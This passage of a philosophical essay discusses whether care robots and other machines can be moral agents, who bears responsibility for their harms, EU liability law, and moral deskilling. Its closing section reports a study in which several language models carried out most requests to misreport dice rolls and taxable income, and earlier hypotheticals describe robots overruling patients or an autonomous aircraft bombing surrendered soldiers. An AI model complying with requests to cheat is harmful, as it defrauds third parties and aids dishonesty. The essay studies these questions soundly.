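Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war with them for a just cause, and he enlists so that he can kill them legally. He obeys every order and all the laws of war, but something still seems wrong with sending him. They argue that people who make grave moral decisions should make them for the right reasons, and that acting for a reason requires either beliefs and desires or the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of an action. They claim that machines have neither, so no machine can act for the right reasons, even if it always does what a good soldier would do.

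The racist is a poor comparison for a robot because he acts for a bad reason, while the robot, on this account, acts for no reason at all. The worry about him is also partly practical, since he may stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching. A robot with no hatred doesn't pose that danger, though it may pose others.

Whether machines have beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. On a functional view, a belief is a state defined by what it does, such as combining with a desire to produce an action. Semler argues that if a nonconscious agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason. Purves and his colleagues also argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody can program it. Semler replies that this objection concerns how engineers program machines and doesn't rule out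 nonconscious agents, which might deliberate much as people do.

That argument defends the possibility of such a machine, but existing machines are less impressive. If an agent acts for a moral reason, its decision should depend on the morally relevant facts and should not change with irrelevant ones. The Andersons' Nao robot partly meets this standard, because the expected harm affects when it contacts the physician. Some language models did worse, because they changed their verdicts when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options.

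### Rules that come from outside

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, asks who supplied a machine's rules rather than what goes on in its mind. A mousetrap follows a rule (close if the pressure on the trigger is high enough) but deserves no praise for catching a mouse because, Hew argues, people supplied the rule. He generalizes this into a test. Let S be a machine, S₁ whatever supplied its rules, S₂ whatever supplied the rules of S₁, and so on. A machine can have several suppliers, so there may be several such chains. If every chain reaches a human being outside S after finitely many steps, then S is not a moral agent.

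A medicine robot trained on nurses' verdicts fails this test. One chain leads from the robot directly to the nurses, and another leads through the training program to its programmer. The robot's rules may change every day, but the program that changes them stays as its programmer wrote it. Hew makes the same point about self-modifying code and about evolutionary computing, in which a program breeds and selects its own solutions by methods that a person specified. He says the Andersons' machines are not moral agents either, however well they perform.

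Adding more machines between a person and the final product doesn't make that product a moral agent. If a person builds a machine that builds another, and so on until the thousandth machine builds a mousetrap, the result is still only a mousetrap. A machine could pass the test only if the chain formed a loop, in which the machine rewrote the system that supplied its rules until nothing of the original human contribution remained. Hew did not call this impossible, but he thought it was beyond any technology foreseeable at the time, and he advised ethicists to watch for it.

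The mousetrap example supports less than Hew concludes from it. A mousetrap differs from a person in where its rules came from, but it also has no concept of a mouse. If lightning fused scraps of metal into a working trap, no human would have supplied its rule, yet it would deserve no more praise. The trap's simplicity is therefore enough to explain why we don't praise it, and the example gives no separate reason to think that a sophisticated machine's origins would disqualify it from moral agency.

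Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, have a better reason for caring about origins. They allow, for the sake of argument, that a robot might have every capacity a moral agent needs, and argue that its history would still prevent it from being responsible. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's stories, a dean wants an easygoing philosopher, Beth, to work as hard as her colleague Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. The two women now have the same values and the same ability to reason about them. Ann's devotion to work is her own, but Beth's doesn't seem to be. The argument about robots then runs as follows:

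1. A morally responsible agent must be autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous if others engineered its values and so bypassed its own control over them.
3. Engineers give robots their values in this way.
4. Therefore, robots can't be morally responsible.

The comparison with Beth is imperfect because the brainwashers overrode values she already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers a related puzzle about imaginary agents who come into existence fully formed. Such an agent can't be responsible for its first action if responsibility requires a certain kind of past, but it might be if responsibility only requires the absence of a bad past, such as brainwashing. A newly switched-on robot is in much the same position, so Hakli and Mäkelä need to show that being engineered is a bad past and not just an unusual beginning.

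### Would people fail these tests?

Parents teach children to share and tell the truth long before the children can judge whether they should. If getting values from other people disqualified someone from being a moral agent, nobody would be one.

Hew answers that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so the chain loops back to her and need not end with somebody else. But he stipulates this, and it needs an explanation. If she supplies her own rules because she can reflect on what her parents taught her, that ability came partly from evolution, so the chain doesn't end with a person. It seems odd for her moral agency to depend on that. Suppose scientists assembled a human embryo from chemicals and it grew up into an ordinary woman. Every chain would then lead to the scientists, but few people would deny that she was a moral agent. If Hew says that she supplies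 her own rules as an adult, he has to say the same of a robot with an equal capacity for reflection.

Hew also requires that the machine's changes erase what people originally gave it. We don't require this of each other. If a woman's parents taught her to be honest, and she has thought hard about it and decided they were right, she deserves as much credit as someone who worked it out alone.

Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that parents have much less control over a child than engineers have over a robot, and that children grow up and argue back. Both points are true, but they make responsibility depend less on how an agent got its values and more on whether it can revise them now. Someone raised in a sect who could never question its teaching might be less responsible than other people. On this interpretation, the argument doesn't disqualify ordinary adults, but it doesn't disqualify every possible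 robot either.

Autonomy requires that a machine be able to change the values its manufacturer gave it, which would probably disqualify any robot a care home would buy. Customers want those values to stay fixed. Arkin's one-way adaptor is sensible for a weapon for the same reason, but it prevents the kind of change that autonomy requires. Gudmunsen describes a similar conflict. He thinks a machine could respond to moral reasons, but that existing designs do so by deferring to people's moral judgements, which prevents them from being autonomous. He suggests letting artificial organisms evolve until they have values of their own. Hew would object that programmers still set the conditions of the evolution. A more practical problem is that independently evolved values might not be ours, a concern van Lier and colleagues raise about artificial moral agents in general. Gudmunsen would welcome some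 difference, because he wants such agents to give people a non-human view of their own biases, but few patients would want a carer chosen for that reason.

### Moral agency without a mind

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much less demanding account, which they called "mind-less morality". They say that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a suitable level, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Interactive means that it and its environment can act on each other. Autonomous means that it can change its own state without an immediate outside cause. Adaptable means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

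A robot that senses an untouched pill, starts a reminder by itself and learns which reminders work could meet all of these conditions. A thermostat that learns its owner's habits could too, if a frail person depends on the heating. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they distinguish being the source of a harm from being responsible for it. On their account, one can call the thermostat a moral agent and modify or disconnect it without claiming that it deserves blame.

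Floridi and Sanders's approach helps investigators who need to identify what caused a harm before they decide which people were at fault. But Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, whose objection Hew endorses, point out that the approach would need a level of abstraction that captures what being *moral* is. The three properties describe a flexible machine. A thermostat that causes harm still makes decisions the same way, without considering anyone's welfare.

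The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn addresses this problem with an account of functional moral agency. She starts from the standard view that a reason for action combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire. A moral reason combines a moral pro-attitude, such as valuing the relief of pain as morally good, with a relevant belief, such as that this tablet will relieve pain. A machine has the functional equivalent of a moral reason if some of its internal states play the same roles. The thermostat doesn't qualify, because none of its states represents anything as morally good. Nao arguably does, in a very small way, because its scores for harm and autonomy combine with its information about the missed dose to produce an action.

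Misselhorn does not claim that such machines are conscious or morally responsible. Their states have meaning only because programmers and users give them meaning, and the machines reproduce only part of human moral thinking and work in narrow domains. Her account therefore conflicts much less with Himma's than it first appears to, because Himma is asking what could deserve blame, while she is asking what could process moral considerations and act on them. She also thinks that machines should not make decisions about human life and death, so one can accept that a robot is a functional moral agent without giving it authority.

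### The problem of owning a moral agent

Critics can combine these doubts into a dilemma. A robot that falls short of full moral agency isn't fit to make moral decisions alone, but it would be wrong to own a robot that is a full moral agent and order it about. Either way, nobody should have a fully autonomous moral robot as a servant.

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, avoids the second problem by insisting that robots remain tools. She uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and thinks owning robots is acceptable because a robot can serve without being a person. She thinks it would be wrong to build robots that we were obliged to treat as persons, and wrong to let people think that ordinary robots are persons. She also opposes giving robots moral responsibility, since people decide a robot's goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how it acquires its intelligence.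 She argues that treating robots as human encourages people to misallocate resources and responsibility, and further dehumanises real people.

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that the problem is especially bad for anyone trying to build a Kantian robot. Kant held that nobody may treat a rational, autonomous agent merely as a means. Engineers who make such an agent to do a job seem to do just that, so a robot that reasoned correctly from Kant's principles would have to conclude that creating it was wrong. This is a serious problem for that project, but it applies only to machines that are autonomous in Kant's sense. A program that only uses Kant's test to check its plans is not.

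Formosa and Ryan can answer both Bryson and Tonkens in this way because most of the machines they defend are explicit ethical agents without consciousness or free will. Owning a car that can choose between two lanes in an emergency doesn't wrong the car. The first half of the dilemma remains, so they have to deny that only a full moral agent is fit to decide. They are probably right about the car, since its passengers need it to choose well in half a second and don't need it to feel remorse. Their claim is harder to defend for a robot that overrules a patient.

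*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status, whose interests matter for their own sake, to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. On this view, even if a conscious robot loved serving people, its contentment wouldn't excuse the designers, because they arranged it for their own benefit.

Bales's argument applies to machines with moral status, which a moral agent might lack. Semler suggests that if only conscious beings can be wronged, a nonconscious moral agent could have duties to us while we had none to it. The dilemma would not arise for such a robot. A Kantian would disagree, because Kant bases dignity on rational agency, not the capacity to suffer. The dilemma therefore holds only on some views of what gives a being moral status.

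It is wrong to own a moral agent, though not to give it instructions. Nurses are full moral agents and take instructions, but they are paid and can resign. A care home could offer a robot the same terms, but the robot might then leave, and the home would lose much of the advantage of buying a machine.

### What collaborators need to know

A carer who uses a robot to lift a patient needs it to take the weight when she expects, stop when she tells it to and detect if the patient winces. If behaviour is all she needs, she can ignore both Hew's argument and Hakli and Mäkelä's, because two robots with the same rules and bodies will lift in the same way, whoever supplied the rules.

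The arguments from consciousness and biology are useful as a warning about where a robot may fail. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems and react quickly, and that a machine without them would need a substitute. Testers should therefore concentrate on situations where nurses rely on sympathy, such as when a patient says she is fine and obviously isn't. Testers can also apply the argument from right reasons by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the robot's decision changes.

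Behdadi and Munthe (2020) consider the general debate about artificial moral agency "practically inert", and propose asking instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents. That question is more useful to a hospital, but whether a robot can be responsible still matters. If it can't, the staff who work with it can't just say "the robot decided", because some person has to answer for the decision.

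The nature of the decision-maker may also matter to the person affected. Semler argues that anyone who objects to robot judges on the grounds that robots aren't conscious has to explain why sentencing in particular requires consciousness. A patient could offer such an explanation for some decisions about her care. She may want anyone who overrides her refusal of a drug to know what it is like to be afraid of one, and to be someone she can reproach afterwards. That would be a reason not to let even an excellent robot overrule her, but hardly a reason to object to the robot choosing when to remind her again.

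## Who is responsible for what the robot decides

Suppose the woman refuses her heart drug one evening when no nurse is on duty. The robot judges that the choice is hers and tells nobody. But an infection has left her confused, and by morning she is in hospital. The manufacturer used accepted methods, the care home chose a robot with a good record, and nobody can sensibly blame the robot. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, where a machine has caused harm but it would be unfair to hold any person fully responsible.

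### Control and foresight

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the premise that a person can fairly be held responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to do something else. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer uses the operating manual to tell the operator what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally do that.

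No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars, none of which was in the original program. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

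Programmers have gradually lost control, from expert systems whose rules they can read and correct to neural networks that keep learning after testing ends. Such networks learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. In Matthias's view, knowing the overall error rate doesn't help, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't occur.

Whether Matthias's argument applies to the medicine robot depends on how engineers built it. If the robot follows a readable rule learned only from competent patients, its designers could have noticed that other patients were left out, and they are responsible for the omission. But if the robot learned during a year in the woman's home that she often refuses a pill and takes it an hour later, nobody wrote or had seen the rule it acted on that evening. Only the second case creates the responsibility gap that Matthias describes.

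Matthias thinks that having a person check every decision would defeat the purpose of many machines. One of his examples is a program that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check the results, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines. This is less convincing for care robots, because a manufacturer could turn off a robot's learning before selling it.

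### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

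Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. And the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices depend on the programmers. He compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

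Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery, knowing that some shells may miss, is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely inaccurate. But an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, and the officer's orders influence but don't determine that choice, so blaming the officer would mean punishing him for a decision he didn't control.

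Sparrow also rules out holding the machine itself responsible, for much the same reason as Himma, because punishment requires suffering and no robot available today can suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders don't control them, but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

The care home case has the same three candidates for responsibility. The manufacturer could not predict what the robot would learn, the manager who installed it did not choose to accept the refusal, and nobody can punish the robot.

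Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death. This premise doesn't transfer easily to medicine. Patients sometimes die from drug reactions that no doctor could have foreseen, and few people think the doctors were wrong to prescribe the drugs. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. But part of his reasoning applies to the care home. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The daughter has a similar claim, which a printout of the robot's sensor readings would not satisfy.

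Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who rejected Floridi and Sanders's account of moral agency, demand that responsibility stay tied to people. This would give manufacturers and care homes a strong reason not to release a robot whose conduct they can't foresee. But it doesn't explain how people could deserve blame for conduct they could neither control nor foresee. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, say that treating these people as a group hardly helps, because the group doesn't have the necessary knowledge and control either. They also deny that a robot could share responsibility as part of a team, arguing that if it can't be a moral agent, it can't be even partly responsible.

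### Blame for letting the robot decide

A natural reply is that the manager did control whether to let the robot decide. If she knew it was unpredictable and left it alone with frail patients anyway, she deserves blame for that. Schieman, in a paper on autonomous weapons, grants that people are in an obvious sense responsible for what lethal robots do if they let them loose. Matthias also accepts a version of this, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", since it concerns the sale and not the particular failure.

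The reply works well when managers are reckless. But suppose the night staff in a group of care homes wrongly accept 20 refusals a year, and careful trials show that robots would wrongly accept only 5. A manager who installs the robots makes the patients safer, and it would be strange to call her reckless, yet five patients a year will still come to harm. The responsibility gap therefore remains when the robot is good enough to justify using it.

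It is also less disturbing in those cases. The daughter may have nobody to blame, but her mother was less likely to be harmed than under the old system. Someone would have to value blame very highly to go back to 20 mistakes just so that there was always a person to hold responsible.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. A care company's chief executive could make the same promise. The daughter would then know whom to confront, and the executive would have a reason to choose the company's robots carefully. But volunteering doesn't give the executive any control over the robot, so if Matthias is right about fair blame,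 the executive still wouldn't deserve blame. She could still apologise, explain and resign if the failures continued, and many families would value that.

### Shared responsibility and insurance

Formosa and Ryan think the philosopher Sven Nyholm has a better model. He proposes "responsibility networks", in which several people share responsibility, instead of a search for one culprit. He gives the analogy of a dog owner, who can be legally and even morally responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

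The analogy is useful because it draws attention to what the owner could have done, such as training the dog, putting it on a lead or keeping it away from children. In the care home, the manufacturer could have tested the robot on confused patients, the manager could have arranged for someone to read its log every morning, and the doctor could have marked the heart drug as one the woman must not miss. Each of them controlled one step and deserves blame for neglecting it. This partly answers Hakli and Mäkelä, because people can share responsibility for a harm that none of them could have predicted. But if everyone took reasonable care and the robot still got it wrong, there is no neglect to blame anyone for.

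The woman needs money for her treatment in any case. For driverless cars, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed requiring every user to pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the risks the cars impose on others. The same scheme could work for care robots. If 10,000 robots caused ten serious injuries a year, each costing €200,000, an annual charge of €200 per robot would cover the total. The scheme is fair even to users who have done nothing wrong, since they all benefit from the robots and expose other people to the risk.

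Formosa and Ryan conclude that regulation or convention can bridge genuine responsibility gaps, for example by making the manufacturer or owner take full legal responsibility. They are right about compensation, since a legislature can decide who pays for an injury, but it can't make someone deserve blame. If a company pays an injured person's bills because a statute requires it to, the payment doesn't show whether anybody did wrong.

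When a robot hurts someone, people want to see a particular individual punished, but nobody is a suitable target. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*. A payment from an insurance fund won't satisfy the wish for punishment. It isn't obvious that anything should, since punishing an innocent manager would add a second injustice. The gap is still a practical danger, because angry people may punish someone who isn't to blame.

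### Blaming the robot, or the nearest person

Formosa and Ryan cite emerging evidence from John Voiklis and colleagues that people tend to blame robots. The worry is that people who blame the robot will stop blaming the company that made it, but they might not, since the daughter could be furious with both. To test this, researchers would need to ask participants how much they blame the robot, its manufacturer and its owner in the same case, and check whether participants who blame the robot more blame the others less.

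Formosa and Ryan reply that people needn't blame the wrong target. If the robot isn't responsible, they say, we can pretend that it is when that helps to improve it, as long as we remember that a developer, owner or user is really responsible. This is sensible advice for engineers correcting a robot, but a grieving family would find it harder to follow, especially if the robot apologised.

The opposite mistake is to blame a person who had little control over the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, a nominal human supervisor may absorb the blame for a machine's failure, protecting the machine's reputation and its makers.

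Arkin's design for military robots shows how this could happen. It includes a "responsibility advisor", which notifies human operators that they are morally responsible for an operation and prompts them to confirm this with their name and duty number. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, doubts that anyone can take on moral responsibility by pushing a button. She thinks it unfair for the operator to take all the blame and the programmers none, when their algorithms largely determine what the robot does. The operator may also have no information except what the system provides. If he knows that it has passed many quality checks, he may trust its decisions over his own judgement. And people can't pay close attention for hours and then intervene within seconds.

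A night nurse could easily end up in this position. Suppose she supervises robots for 40 patients, and each robot sends her six decisions to approve during an eight-hour shift. That makes 240 decisions, with two minutes for each if she does nothing else. She will approve most of them without checking. If one is the decision to accept the confused woman's refusal, the record will show that a qualified nurse agreed to it. The company can say that a human made the decision, although she had no realistic chance to make it well.

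Adding a supervisor can therefore appear to close a care home's responsibility gap while making the outcome less fair. The supervisor's approval justifies blaming her only if she had the time, information and authority to disagree. What counts as meaningful human control is a further question about how people and robots divide their work.

### Defective products in European law

European law now handles much of the compensation problem without deciding who was at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still apply to earlier products. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide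 dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft of its law, though the responsible government department said it would meet the deadline.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her to suffer damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold, the needs of its intended users and, if its whole purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The last two factors would help a confused patient whose medicine robot let her miss a vital dose.

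The family would probably struggle to explain what went wrong inside a neural network, but the directive allows for this. If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

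Manufacturers also lose part of the excuse that Matthias gave them. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, which includes software it can still update. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes that manufacturers may be liable when a learning product develops unexpected harmful behaviour.

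Another defence comes closer to Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The manufacturer might say that nobody could have known the robot would learn to accept this refusal. The family could answer that learning robots are known to pick up bad habits, and that the defect was letting this one learn unsupervised. The result would depend on how specifically the court described the defect. Member states can restrict this defence under certain conditions.

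The directive also gives some protection against the moral crumple zone. If a defect and a nurse's mistake together cause an injury, the nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The patient's own fault can reduce it, but a court would be unlikely to treat a confused woman's refusal as her fault.

However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that is not for professional use. Suppose the woman had been competent and the robot had reported her to the doctor against her will. This would have wronged her, but she would have no claim under the directive unless she suffered one of these kinds of damage, though she might have one under other laws, such as those on data protection. A manufacturer therefore risks paying for injuries if its robot respects too many refusals, but risks much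 less if the robot overrides too many. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason to build robots that report everything.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive mainly concerns manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a family that wants to sue the care home for using the robot badly usually has to rely on national law. A second directive would have made such cases easier by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission published the proposal on 28 September 2022, according to the European Parliament's official history of it, *AI liability directive*.

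In February 2025, the Commission revealed its plan to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal through a notice in the Official Journal of 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). A year later, some politicians want to revive the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided.

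Italy has acted alone. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation, access to evidence and the right to sue the liability insurer directly. The United Kingdom has not changed its law, but its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

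The Italian decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. A manager who left a high-risk robot unsupervised despite such a duty could therefore be prosecuted for her own omission, which she did control. If she had provided every safeguard and the robot had still misjudged the refusal, she would have committed no such crime, and the daughter would still have nobody to blame.

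## What happens to people who hand moral decisions to machines

Handing a care home's moral decisions to robots could change the people who live and work there, even if the robots were excellent and the home were fully insured. Nurses would no longer deal with residents who refuse medicine, and they might get worse at it.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 that people may lose their moral skills if they pass moral work to machines, a loss she calls *moral deskilling*. Formosa and Ryan compare this to the Luddites' fear, which proved correct, that new machinery would replace their weaving skills. Everybody needs some moral skill, however, whereas few people now need to weave by hand. The worry is greatest in care work, where staff exercise important moral skills and vulnerable people depend on them.

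A nurse whose patients refuse medicine five times a week deals with about 260 refusals a year. She learns to tell patients who have made up their minds from those who are frightened of the side effects. If a robot handled all but the hardest 2%, she would see about five refusals a year, with no easy ones to learn from, and if the robot were fully autonomous, she would see none.

This could harm patients even if the robot were very good, because the home would still need people with the nurse's skill. Somebody has to take over when the robot breaks down and supply new verdicts to train it on when values change. Nurses who had rarely handled a refusal would do both jobs badly, and nobody would notice the problem while the robot was working well.

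Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give another reason to worry, which applies even if robots work properly. Aristotle thought that to live well, people need to live morally and gain moral understanding through practice. On this view, a nurse who leaves every hard decision to a machine loses something, even if her patients do just as well. But people don't usually refuse help in order to build their character, and they don't want more fires to give firefighters a chance to be brave. A patient in danger could reasonably object that she isn't responsible for the nurse's moral development.

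Formosa and Ryan reply that a single AMA in a laboratory doesn't erode anyone's moral skills. In their view, the danger arises only if AMAs become widespread and people hand over much of their moral work. That is a reason to limit which tasks people hand over and how often, not a reason to avoid building AMAs. They think it would be "morally perverse" to reject better decision makers just so that people can keep making worse decisions. People could also practise their moral skills in other ways, such as dealing with one another, deciding how to live, reading novels, or working through moral problems in video games and simulations.

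Sison and Redín object that this reply treats all moral practice as equivalent, contrary to ordinary experience. They point out that most people would find it creepy if someone fell in love with a bot, though nobody finds it strange when two people fall in love. Their example is about relationships, but they are probably right about practice too. A nurse can learn a good deal by rehearsing a refusal with an actor, but she can't rehearse staying patient at four in the morning with someone who may really die. Nor will any novel teach her to tell delirium from stubbornness.

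Sison and Redín also ask why anyone should restrict AMAs to a few people or areas of life if they are beneficial, and how we would choose which. This question is hard for Formosa and Ryan because, if the robot is better than the nurses, every refusal left to a nurse for practice puts a patient at slightly greater risk. Hospitals already accept a similar risk when they let junior doctors treat patients under supervision, because future patients will need experienced doctors. Formosa and Ryan could defend limits on AMAs in the same way, but they would then have to accept that it isn't always perverse to let people make worse decisions than a machine would.

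Both sides argue from what seems plausible, and neither cites a measurement of lost moral skill. Researchers could measure it by giving robots to some wards and not others, then testing all the nurses a year later without the robots. The test would be difficult to score because experienced nurses disagree about how long to respect a refusal, whereas an examiner can count the tumours a doctor misses on a set of scans. The test would have to focus on parts of the skill with clearer answers, such as noticing that a patient is confused.

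Machines that only advise could cause deskilling too, if nurses got used to accepting the advice instead of thinking for themselves. Formosa and Ryan suggest that AMAs could take this role, joining people's moral deliberations but leaving the final decision to them. The software could help preserve a nurse's skill by hiding its recommendation until she had entered her own, though this would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

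### Getting in the way

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins tell two stories about alcohol that show how a machine can get in its user's way. In the first, a woman fleeing her violent partner has been drinking, so her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Someone who thinks nobody should ever drive after drinking would approve. A utilitarian might want the car to start because driving away could save her life, but not if she would then crash and hurt two other people.

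Formosa and Ryan think a car able to weigh a drunk driver's reasons would do better than a fixed lock, but it would also have to find out whether the driver was in danger. Suppose 1,000 drunk drivers tell their cars that they are escaping from violence, and 50 of them are telling the truth. If the cars accept 90% of the true stories and 10% of the false ones, they let 45 people escape and put 95 other drunk drivers on the road. Better moral reasoning wouldn't improve these figures, because the cars would still lack the facts.

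A sober neighbour could drive the woman away, or take her in and ring the police. The neighbour can do this without better moral principles than the car because she has better options, though the neighbour may be out or refuse to believe the story. Designers could also give the car better options, such as an emergency button that lets it travel one mile and calls the police. This would still be a fixed rule, but it would get the woman out of the house and discourage most liars. If the car could drive itself, she wouldn't have to drive drunk.

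In the second story, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. A robot with a fixed limit of three glasses would refuse both someone on strong sleeping pills and someone celebrating a ninetieth birthday, while a robot that fetches whatever its owner asks for would bring the wine despite the pills. A robot that could reason could take both the pills and the birthday into account. Formosa and Ryan think a human relative should usually fetch the wine, depending on how drunk the person is, because we don't normally overrule people to maximise their health. They add that EthEl, the Andersons' program for elder care, may be better able than many people to handle such conflicts, since it has explicit principles and expert judgements to guide it.

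This overrates principles. Most relatives already know that health matters and that adults can decide what to drink. It helps them to know whether she drinks this much every night or only on the anniversary of her husband's death. A relative can also pour a small glass, or sit down and ask what is wrong. But some relatives are bossy, and a robot with no wish to control her might respect her choices more than they do.

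A care robot with excellent judgement would fetch a woman wine whenever she was entitled to it. But if she can't walk to the kitchen, she still gets the wine only because the robot agrees. Some people would mind this even if the robot never refused, just as an adult might mind having to ask a generous parent for money. They could make the same complaint about a human carer who kept the key to the drinks cupboard. This objection is a reason to let the woman set the robot's limits herself while she is sober and competent.

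This harm requires a machine that controls something the person can't easily get another way. The machine doesn't need full moral autonomy, or any moral reasoning, since an ordinary ignition lock can trap the woman in the first story. But a robot that warned the elderly drinker about her pills and then fetched the wine would leave the choice to her.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People may also behave worse when they can get a machine to act for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

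Some participants reported die rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others had to use a simple program. One group wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. Another group chose example reports to train the program, and about 50% were honest. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

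Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The 15% figure may overstate the dial's effect, because the study counted all five middle settings as partial cheating. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

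In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. They did not ask the machine to cheat more often than the human, but the machines complied more often with requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the human agents refused, even though they lost money.

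A final study used a more realistic task, in which people reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than humans, on average wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the dice task.

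Developers have since replaced all these models, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The results about dials and training examples don't depend on the models, because those studies used simple programs. But the stakes were a few cents, and people might be more careful with a patient's health. Other research is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation had a good effect in a game about a shared danger. But it also cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much with a machine as with a person.

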